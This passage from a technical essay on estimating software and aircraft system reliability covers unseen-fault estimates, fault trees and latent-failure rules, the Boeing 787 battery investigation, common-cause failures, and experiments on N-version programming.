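The reason is that any of the 10,000 tests, had it come last, would have revealed a new fault only if no other test had triggered the same one. Only three tests meet that condition, the ones that triggered C, D and E, so the next test should have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of revealing a new fault.

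Counting the faults seen exactly once is hard to combine with ordinary debugging. If engineers repair each fault as soon as it appears, no fault can appear twice, and the count becomes meaningless. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) describes a similar problem in public bug archives, where most defects have one report however many users met them. The paper recommends automatic crash reports, which record every encounter.

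The estimate is zero when no fault has appeared exactly once. This includes the case where no test has failed, which is what a manufacturer hopes for late in the testing of critical software. Suppose one fault remains and has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each test. In 100,000 tests, there is a 90 per cent chance that it never appears, which makes the estimate zero even though the fault is still there. There is a 9 per cent chance that it appears exactly once, which makes the estimate 10⁻⁵ even though no undiscovered fault is left. The average estimate over many such test runs is almost exactly right, but nearly every individual estimate is wrong.

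The estimate is conservative only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas present it as a conservative upper bound. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common faults, the average estimate after 50 encounters was 0.081, slightly above the average true value of 0.077, but the estimate equalled or exceeded the true value in only 57 per cent of samples. A manufacturer deciding whether to release a product has only one sample. They suggest adding a margin for sampling error, which would help, but the margin can be large. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, cite results in which the worst-case error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n for n tests, so after a million tests it is on the order of one in a thousand. Their own method searches for a better formula for each sample and reduces the mean squared error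 by about a fifth, far too little to establish a probability as low as 10⁻⁹.

Engineers can avoid an estimate of zero by counting something more plentiful than faults. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treated each path through the program as a species and counted the paths that only one input had taken. The chance of finding a new path then serves as an upper limit on the chance of finding a new fault. Böhme tested his estimators on six open-source programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found reasonably little bias. But the limit may not cover a fault that depends on a particular number rather than on a new path.

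Many fuzzers also favour inputs similar to those that have already triggered new program behaviour, so their tests are not a random sample. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research showing that earlier estimates significantly understated the remaining risk in this kind of fuzzing. In 72-hour experiments, *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) found that some fuzzers kept finding bugs while the amount of code reached stayed largely flat. The fact that a fuzzer has stopped reaching new code is therefore weak evidence that few faults remain.

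### Repairs that add faults

Growth models and the N/(et) bound normally assume that every repair works and adds no new fault. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is easy to adjust for failed repairs. If each fault causes d failures before engineers correct it, the bound becomes Nd/(et), so it triples if every fault takes three attempts to fix.

New faults, such as the vulnerability that came with the A320's L104 update, are harder to allow for because nothing limits how frequent they may be. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that hardly anyone had studied how to model repairs that can introduce new faults. They saw only one way to regain confidence, which was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

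Repairing a rare fault can add more risk than it removes. Removing a fault that appears once in 5,000 years prevents 0.0002 failures a year. If the repair has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that appears once a year, it adds 0.01 failures a year on average, fifty times as many as it prevents. For software with some hundreds of months of use, Adams advised that a typical customer should generally wait for a fault to cause trouble before installing the fix. Waiting is reasonable for an office computer, but not when a known fault could destroy an aircraft.

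### Tests that differ from use

The results also apply only to the conditions of the test. A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in real use, and how often each occurs. How often a fault causes a failure depends on this profile, so a fault that rarely does so in testing may do so often in service.

The number of faults that random testing finds can depend more on the distribution of the inputs than on which inputs happen to be drawn. Shape of Code describes an experiment in which using different random numbers changed the number of faults detected by at most 10 to 20 per cent. Changing the input distribution had a significantly larger effect.

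Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculated how much a change of profile could weaken the N/(et) bound. In his simplest example, a program has a common section followed by two branches of equal length. During testing, 99 per cent of runs take the first branch and 1 per cent the second. In service, the runs divide equally. The second branch now runs 50 times as often as before, and faults there have had little chance to show themselves. Averaged over the three sections, the bound rises by a factor of

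(1 + 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01) ÷ 3 ≈ 17

If testers had divided their runs equally between the branches, the bound would have stayed the same however later use was split between them. Bishop thought a whole real program probably couldn't be tested this evenly, because loops repeat some sections and one decision often restricts the next. Testing seldom-used parts separately can reduce the imbalance. His calculation assumes that a fault's failure rate rises only in proportion to how often its code runs, so it would miss a case where the code runs just as often as before but receives more of the values that make it fail.

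## Fault trees and component failures that stay hidden

Physical parts are easier to assess than programs because most of them have a service record. A lock that fails once in 100,000 hours has failed often enough, across many aircraft, for engineers to estimate its failure rate. They then have to use the failure rates of thousands of parts to estimate the probability of losing the aircraft, and they start by listing the functions the aircraft must perform.

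### From functions to parts

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and ask what would happen if each function were lost, worked wrongly or worked at the wrong moment. A thrust reverser that fails to open on a long, dry runway might be a minor failure condition, while one that opens in flight could be catastrophic. Engineers do not yet consider which part would cause the failure. The assessment produces a list of failure conditions, each with a severity class that determines its permitted probability.

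The FAA wants engineers to identify and classify hazards early, while the design can still change. It also wants them to consider failure conditions in combination, since several that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic together. No procedure guarantees a complete list of hazards, and the FAA's guidance relies on experienced judgment to find them all. If engineers rate a hazard as less severe than it is, as Boeing did with a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, they use too lenient a probability target in the rest of the analysis.

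A failure modes and effects analysis works upwards from the parts. Engineers list the ways each part can fail. A lock, for example, might break, jam shut or send a "locked" signal when it is open. For each failure, they record the effect on the system and the aircraft, how often to expect it and whether anyone would notice.

Engineers cannot feasibly analyze every element of a modern microchip, so they usually treat a whole unit as one item and list the ways its function can go wrong. They can compensate for the lost detail by assuming that every failure of the unit causes the condition they are worried about. But the FAA warns that these analyses typically cover only the dominant ways of failing, and not obscure ones such as an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can defeat the monitor.

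### Gates and cut sets

A fault tree links the hazards to the parts. The analyst puts one failure condition at the top and works down through its causes to basic events, most of them part failures from the failure modes analysis. Causes are joined by gates, and the event above a gate occurs either when all the events below it occur (an AND gate) or when any one of them does (an OR gate).

Suppose a reverser opens in flight if its primary lock breaks AND its secondary lock lets go. The secondary lock lets go if it breaks OR if a control unit releases it by mistake. Each lock breaks at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the control unit makes its mistake at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. For a ten-hour flight that starts with everything working, the calculation is:

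1. Each basic event has a probability of about λT, where T is the exposure time, the time between two moments at which the part is known to be working. Each lock therefore has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the mistaken release has one of 10⁻⁵.
2. At the OR gate the analyst adds: 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Strictly, the analyst should subtract the chance of both events happening, but that is only 10⁻⁹.
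3. At the AND gate the analyst multiplies: 10⁻⁴ × 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. This assumes that the failures are independent, which supposedly separate channels often are not.
4. Dividing by ten hours gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The same tree has two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to open the reverser. In one, both locks break, and in the other, the primary lock breaks and the control unit releases the secondary lock. All three events together would also open the reverser, but that combination isn't minimal because it includes an event that isn't needed. In a large tree, the analyst can estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the cut sets. A cut set with one event would violate the ban on single failures.

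The exposure time, T, can matter more than the failure rate. If the crew would notice a broken secondary lock, T is one flight. If they would not, and mechanics test the lock every 1,000 hours, T is 1,000 hours, and just before a test the probability that the lock is broken is about 10⁻². The probability of losing both locks is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per flight, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is a hundred times the limit even though the locks' failure rate is unchanged.

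### A design that meets the average

The FAA's circular gives an example with seven minimal cut sets for an unnamed catastrophic failure condition, on an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. In the table, A marks an active failure, which must happen during the flight, and L marks a latent failure, which may have happened earlier. Each probability is a failure rate per hour multiplied by an exposure time.

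| Cut set | Active failures | Latent failures | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1: 10⁻⁷ × 2.5 h = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | L1: 4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 h = 4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | A2: 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.5 h = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | L3: 10⁻⁶ × 10 h = 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | A4: 10⁻⁵ × 2.5 h = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | L3: 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | A4: 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | L5: 10⁻⁶ × 10 h = 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | A2: 5 × 10⁻⁵; A5: 10⁻⁶ × 2.5 h = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | None | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
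| 6 | A3: 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 2.5 h = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | L4: 10⁻⁷ × 10 h = 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7 | A2: 5 × 10⁻⁵ | L1: 4 × 10⁻³; L2: 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 100 h = 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The seven add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. The limit is per flight hour, so the analyst divides by 2.5:

2.2 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 2.5 ≈ 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Every cut set has at least two events, and the total is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. That total is somewhat pessimistic, because multiplying by the whole interval between checks gives the probability of a latent failure just before a check, which is about twice the average over the interval. This design would have met the FAA's numerical guideline until 2024, but it fails the current US rule.

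### Limits on hidden failures

An average can hide a few aircraft in a dangerous state. With checks every 1,000 hours, L1 is present about 0.2 per cent of the time, so about two aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 would be flying with it at any moment. On those two, A1 alone would be catastrophic, and the risk would be at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit.

Far fewer aircraft have L3, but those that do are in much greater danger. Either A2 or A4 would destroy such an aircraft, and their rates add up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 30,000 times the limit. This hardly affects the average because L3 is rare and lasts at most ten hours.

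The FAA's 2024 rule addresses catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, at least one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that it is impractical to add more protection. Two numerical limits then apply:

- **Remaining risk:** once a latent failure is present, the active failures that would complete the catastrophe must have a combined probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
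- **Latency:** the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure must have a total probability of no more than 1/1000.

In the example, L1 has a probability of 4 × 10⁻³, four times the latency limit. L3 does not meet the limit on remaining risk, because 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour is too high even with the factor of two that the FAA can allow at this level. The circular's table mislabels the two per-flight probabilities, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, as hourly when it compares them with the limit. The correct hourly figures are lower, but the conclusion is the same.

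A design can meet both limits and still exceed the limit for a catastrophic condition. A latent failure probability of 1/1000 and an active failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour combine to give 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times that limit. If the latent failure is at its limit, the active failure rate has to be on the order of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The FAA gave two reasons for the change. First, accidents and incidents had occurred partly because design standards did not control latent failures well enough, and the old rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft that one latent failure could leave one more failure away from a catastrophe. Second, the standards were inconsistent. Different advisory groups had proposed different limits for different systems, so the FAA (2006) set up a working group of manufacturers and regulators to reconcile them. The group distinguished the average risk from the "specific risk",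 the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition.

In its 2010 report, the FAA group found that regulators had been limiting the remaining risk to values between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, negotiated for each new aircraft. The group disagreed most about latent failures, which drew seven dissenting opinions. The group identified no measurable safety benefit from its proposals and saw consistency as their main advantage. There is a good argument for limiting how long an aircraft may fly one failure away from catastrophe, but the choice of 1/1000 over, say, 1/500 was a compromise between safety, existing designs and the amount of analysis required.

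EASA adopted the group's recommendations in January 2020. The FAA's first draft went further, applying the 1/1000 limit to every significant latent failure, meaning any that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, objected that the limit would apply even where three or four other failures also had to happen to cause the condition. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance, as one acceptable way to comply, and kept the 1/1000 limit as law only for the two-failure cases.

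### From calculation to mandatory checks

The latency limit translates directly into a maintenance interval. Since the probability of a latent failure is about λT, keeping it below 1/1000 means

T ≤ 1/(1000λ)

For L1, with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the longest permitted interval is 250 hours instead of 1,000. For the reverser's secondary lock, with a rate of 10⁻⁵, it is 100 hours.

Testing for L3 every five hours instead of every ten would not help meet the limit on remaining risk, because the limit assumes that L3 has already happened. The manufacturer would need more reliable active parts, another layer of protection or a way to detect L3 before each flight. Detecting L3 before each flight would take it outside the two-failure rule.

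If the safety case depends on a check, that check can become a certification maintenance requirement, a scheduled task that the manufacturer must list in the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. Under the FAA's accepted procedure, the analysis identifies candidate tasks and a committee of experts decides which become mandatory. Airlines already did such inspections as industry practice, but the old US rules did not require manufacturers to establish them.

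The FAA expects manufacturers to eliminate a latent failure where practical, normally with a monitor that alerts the crew, and otherwise to have the system test itself, for example at power-up. It prefers both to maintenance checks. Maintenance carries its own risk, so if meeting the 1/1000 limit would mean dismantling something complicated beside the runway, checking it less often in a proper workshop may be safer. The FAA also allows controlled extensions of the intervals between checks, on the grounds that the underlying probabilities are uncertain. This reasoning is odd, because an estimated failure rate is as likely to be too low as too high.

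### What the calculation leaves out

Errors in failure rates multiply within each cut set. If every true failure rate were three times the one used in the FAA's example, each two-event cut set would be nine times as probable and the three-event set 27 times as probable, raising the total from 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ to about 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The rates are also meant for mature parts, after the period of early failures from manufacturing defects, so the calculation depends on mechanics replacing parts before they wear out.

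Fault trees assign no failure rate to people, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the errors of pilots or mechanics. If specialists judge that the crew would recognise a warning and have time to act, the analysis may assume that the crew will act correctly.

Design faults do not fit into the calculation either. An analyst could add a box labeled "control logic wrong" but would have no failure rate to assign to it, and shorter maintenance intervals would not remove the fault.

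The calculation also covers only events that analysts listed and connected to the top of the tree. Omitting a cause has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. The tree for the Boeing 787's batteries included the part that failed and the way it failed, but the analysts had connected that failure to the wrong consequence.

### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, a Japan Airlines 787 was parked at a gate in Boston when cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic opened the electronics bay and found two flames at the battery of the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Nine days later, a main battery of the same model vented on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. The FAA then grounded the US 787 fleet.

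The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reconstructs how the manufacturers had assessed the battery. Boeing contracted the electrical subsystem to Thales, which subcontracted the battery to GS Yuasa in Japan. If one of the battery's eight lithium-ion cells overheats, reactions inside it can produce still more heat until the cell bursts its vent, a process called thermal runaway.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing classed a battery venting smoke and fire as catastrophic, and one venting smoke without fire as hazardous. According to the analysis, only overcharging could cause a fire, so Boeing required protection that would make overcharging extremely improbable. Boeing also listed a short circuit inside a cell, but only as a cause of venting without fire.

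That judgment relied heavily on a test in November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged, preproduction battery to create a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. The companies concluded that thermal runaway would stay within one cell. They told the NTSB that they had done other nail tests on batteries but had no documentation for it to review.

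The test took place at the normal temperature of the electronics bay, about 10 to 15°C, although the battery could operate at up to 70°C. The test battery was also ungrounded, whereas a battery in an aircraft is grounded. After the incidents, investigators repeated the test at 70°C with an ungrounded battery, and the runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators tested three more batteries. The runaway spread in both grounded batteries, one of which was at only 30°C, but not in the ungrounded one, which was also at 30°C.

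GS Yuasa estimated the rate of venting from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. Boeing used this estimate to put the rate of cell venting at about one in 10 million flight hours, which just met the limit for a hazardous condition. The NTSB considered the method normal for parts that come from a controlled process and work under similar stresses. But it found no documented comparison of how the industrial and aircraft cells were used or of their operating environments. Industrial cells, for example, do not go through repeated changes of altitude.

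When the second battery vented, the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. The comparison is:

- predicted rate: 1 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10⁻⁷ per hour
- observed rate: 2 ÷ 52,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour
- observed ÷ predicted ≈ 385

Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours was 0.0052, and the probability of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. If the prediction was for each battery rather than each aircraft, the two batteries aboard would double the hours, and the observed rate would still be about 190 times the predicted rate.

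As flight hours accumulated, the observed failure rate moved closer to the predicted rate but was still far above it. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB, 2014) counted three cases of overheating cells in fewer than 250,000 flight hours, about 120 times the predicted rate. The JTSB called the original calculation "probably inappropriate" and noted that the fault tree it received contained no assessment of heat spreading from cell to cell.

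In 2006 the FAA had written that lithium-ion batteries were significantly more prone to thermal runaway than older types, and it had set special conditions requiring the design to prevent runaway. Boeing had considered and dismissed the possibility that runaway could spread, but its safety assessment did not state this as an assumption, which made it harder for reviewers to challenge. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* attributes the incident both to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and to the FAA's failure to notice this.

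In its 2024 circular, the FAA tells applicants to justify their assumptions and data, and to build in extra margin where they cannot. The FAA presents this guidance as its response to an NTSB recommendation from this case, but Boeing had already used a draft with similar advice when it certified the 787. Better guidance may help, but someone still has to recognise which assumptions need testing.

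### The value of the tree's structure

Defenders of fault trees can accept much of this criticism because they don't consider the final number the main result. The FAA introduced numerical probabilities to help judge whether complex systems had enough redundancy, and it also recommends using fault trees without numbers to check whether apparent redundancy is real.

In the FAA's example, A2 appears in three of the seven cut sets, so a more reliable part there would make all three less likely. L1 and L3 each appear in two. Cut set 1 contributes 45 per cent of the total, and it would remain the largest of the two-event sets even if every failure rate were wrong by the same factor. An engineer can use these comparisons to improve the design even if the total is not exactly 0.9 × 10⁻⁹.

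Boeing's eventual repair of the 787 battery was also a change of structure. Boeing altered the battery to stop runaway from spreading and put it in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure is meant to contain a fire in the whole battery, so it protects the aircraft even if another estimate of the venting rate is wrong by a factor of hundreds.

This defence works only if the analysts draw the right branches. In the original assessment, Boeing found no catastrophic single failure of the battery. If the analysts had connected an internal short circuit to a battery fire, the tree would have contained a catastrophic cut set with one event. The design would then have broken the ban on single failures, even at a rate of one in 10 million hours.

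## Redundant systems and the faults they share

Fault trees can make redundancy look very effective, because the analyst multiplies probabilities at every AND gate. Suppose a flight-control system has two channels, either of which can do the whole job, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. On a one-hour flight, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. A third channel reduces it to 10⁻¹⁵, and a fourth to 10⁻²⁰. At that rate, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft considered earlier would lose all four channels about once in 30 trillion years, which is more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

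No real system is that reliable. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is correct only if the failure of one channel doesn't change the others' chance of failing, and channels on the same aircraft always have something in common.

### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent parts for one shared reason. According to the FAA, possible reasons include leaking fluids, local fires, excessive voltage and sensors that feed several systems. In July 1989 a fan disc in the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, burst over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew could steer only by varying the thrust of the other two engines, and 112 of the 296 people aboard died.

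The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for such events. Beta (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures that have a cause which disables the other channels too. For two channels and a flight of T hours,

probability that both fail ≈ [(1 − β)λT]² + βλT

The first term covers separate failures that happen on the same flight, and the second covers shared ones. If 1 per cent of failures are shared, the two channels in the example give

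(0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is a thousand times the independent estimate and a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Adding a third channel would shrink the first term but leave the second at 10⁻⁷. To bring the total down to about 10⁻⁹ with these channels, engineers would have to reduce β to one in 10,000.

The result depends almost entirely on β, which is hard to measure. At a β of 1 per cent, engineers would see an average of one shared failure per hundred channel failures, and a hundred failures at this rate take 10 million channel-hours. A new design has no such record, so engineers use a value from older equipment or choose one from a checklist of precautions. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, although a fluid leak might reach only two of three. It is useful mainly for showing that even a small β invalidates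 the multiplication.

### Three checks on independence

The FAA's guidance for aircraft concentrates on finding and removing shared causes. It describes three kinds of analysis for finding them, each with a different starting point.

In **zonal safety analysis**, engineers examine the aircraft one area at a time. Suppose the wiring for both locks of a thrust reverser runs through the same bundle, close to a sharp bracket. The fault tree shows the locks as two separate boxes, but an engineer studying that part of the aircraft can see that one chafed bundle might release both. The engineers also consider mistakes mechanics might make in a crowded space, and installers' choices about routing and clearances.

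**Particular risk analysis** starts with an event outside the systems, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning or a fire. Engineers trace everything the event could damage, directly or through a chain of further failures. For a burst tyre, they would work out where the fragments could go and whether pipes from two hydraulic systems lie in the way.

**Common mode analysis** starts with the fault tree. Wherever the calculation multiplies two probabilities, engineers look for a reason both events might happen together, such as a misread specification, a bad batch of parts or a repeated maintenance error. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar. The engines lost their oil during the flight, and the crew landed in Miami on one they had managed to restart.

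If a check finds a connection, the manufacturer can separate the parts, put a barrier between them or give them different power supplies. If it can't remove the connection, it has to treat the two failures as one. The checks produce a list of shared causes but no estimate of how many the engineers missed, so the accuracy of a calculated probability of 10⁻¹⁰ depends on how thorough the search was.

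A thorough search for shared causes of physical breakdown can be fairly convincing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider it reasonable to assume that channels break down independently if they have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding from their surroundings, but they do not extend this assumption to design faults.

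### Copies of a design fault

Two identical computers share design faults, such as the one in the altimeter logic described earlier, even when they are installed at opposite ends of an aircraft. If both receive the same inputs, β for such a fault is 1.

When one copy of a program fails, another sometimes keeps running, because the copies read their sensors at slightly different moments and hold different data in memory. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite records from Tandem, whose computers ran two copies of the software. The second copy kept the system going in 82 per cent of software failures. In a separate experiment, researchers took inputs that had made a program fail, changed them slightly and ran it again. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. Small differences help with faults that need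 an exact coincidence of timing or data, but they would not help with an altimeter that keeps reading zero.

A stronger defence is to write the program more than once. In N-version programming, N teams work separately from the same specification, the computers run all the versions, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. With two versions there is no majority, but a disagreement still reveals that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed for long enough, since the crew could land without it. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between the programs turned the signals red.

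Some advocates hoped that voting would reduce the need for expensive testing, because each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. These savings depended on the versions failing independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

To test that assumption, Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a version of the same program without discussing it. The program used simulated radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depended on 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, and each run produced 241 results to check.

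The students wrote 27 versions, nine in Virginia and 18 in California. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which researchers had already tested on several million cases.

The versions did well individually. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 per cent. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, and chance would normally change that figure by only about 11 in either direction. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected. Eight versions failed at once on two of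 the inputs.

Intelligent people working separately could easily make some of these mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but it gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these angles. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one version, and the shared faults were not confined to one university.

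Voting still reduced the average failure rate. In a later reply to critics, Knight and Leveson put it at 0.00004 per input for three-version systems, against 0.0007 for single versions, an improvement of nearly 20 times. If versions with the same individual rates had failed independently, the three-version rate would have been about 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600 times. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions. A manufacturer that chose three versions could not know in advance whether it would get one of these less reliable systems.

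### The dispute over the experiment

The most persistent critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA experiment with six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares the versions' answers. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs had often made both fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not published a statistical test of whether their versions failed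 independently. Their 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.

Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the faulty versions agree on it. If all three answers differ, the voter can at least detect that something has failed. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure anyway, because the system had not done its job. Which view is right depends on what the larger system can do once the failure is detected. A railway can stop its trains, but an aircraft in flight needs some other way to stay under control.

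Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. The programs were small and most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a larger study organised by NASA, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. Its researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Three-version systems failed on 0.02 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for single versions. Both experiments therefore support using several versions, but not calculating a system's failure rate by multiplying the rates of its versions.

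### Why separate teams fail together

Teams that never communicate can still make related mistakes, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a given job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that would fail on it. Hiring two separate teams is like drawing two programs at random. On any particular input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, however, the system meets many different inputs, and the probability that both fail is the average of θ² over all of them. By the definition of variance,

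average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the estimate that assumes independence. The variance is never negative, so the true figure is either equal to that estimate or worse.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, a tenth of all programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Then:

- One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.
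- Two versions both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.
- The independent estimate is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

The pair fails a tenth as often as one version, but a hundred times as often as you would expect from multiplying the two failure rates. If the first version has failed, the input must have been a hard one, so the second has a 10 per cent chance of failing instead of 0.1 per cent. The versions would fail independently only if every input were equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications. Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had been most difficult, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

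Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a majority vote would need to bring the probability of failure below 10⁻⁹. In their example, the average version failed on 0.02 per cent of inputs. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but under the model 17 were needed. Adding versions can also make failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails with probability 0.648, and a vote among a very large number almost certainly fails.

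### Deliberately different methods

The model treats both teams as if they worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller relaxed this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Their teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, so that inputs which are hard for one team may be easy for the other. With difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B for the two methods, the formula becomes

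probability that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard for each method, but not necessarily the same 1 per cent. If only half of these are hard for both methods, the pair fails on 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005 of inputs, half as many as before. If none are hard for both, the pair never fails, which is better than if the two methods failed independently.

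This is a good reason to make teams work differently, but it doesn't provide a number for a safety case. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and in Knight and Leveson's data the correlation was positive. The most different method also isn't always the best choice. If it produces much less reliable programs, a pair that includes one of them can be less reliable than two programs written with the better method.

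Cost has always limited the use of multiple versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting again with many versions of a program written from one specification. If the same language model writes every version, its weak points could make the same inputs hard for all of them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

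### Why testing cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli showed why it is impractical for a manufacturer to avoid this argument by measuring how often its own versions fail together, given the reliability that aircraft need.

With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so no pair can fail together more often than the system is allowed to fail. If the system's limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the manufacturer has to show that each pair also meets that limit, which takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

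Assuming independence seems to remove the problem, because the manufacturer then needs to measure only the individual versions. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. The estimated rate at which two fail together is

3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

Without the assumption, the same measurements are compatible with anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

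A long test without a joint failure would not justify assuming independence either. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour but fail together at 10⁻⁷, the same figures as in the beta-factor example. In a hundred years of testing, or 876,000 hours, each version would fail about nine times. The expected number of joint failures would be 0.088, so the testers would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing none. They might reasonably conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for a three-version system, which would be more than 300 times too low.

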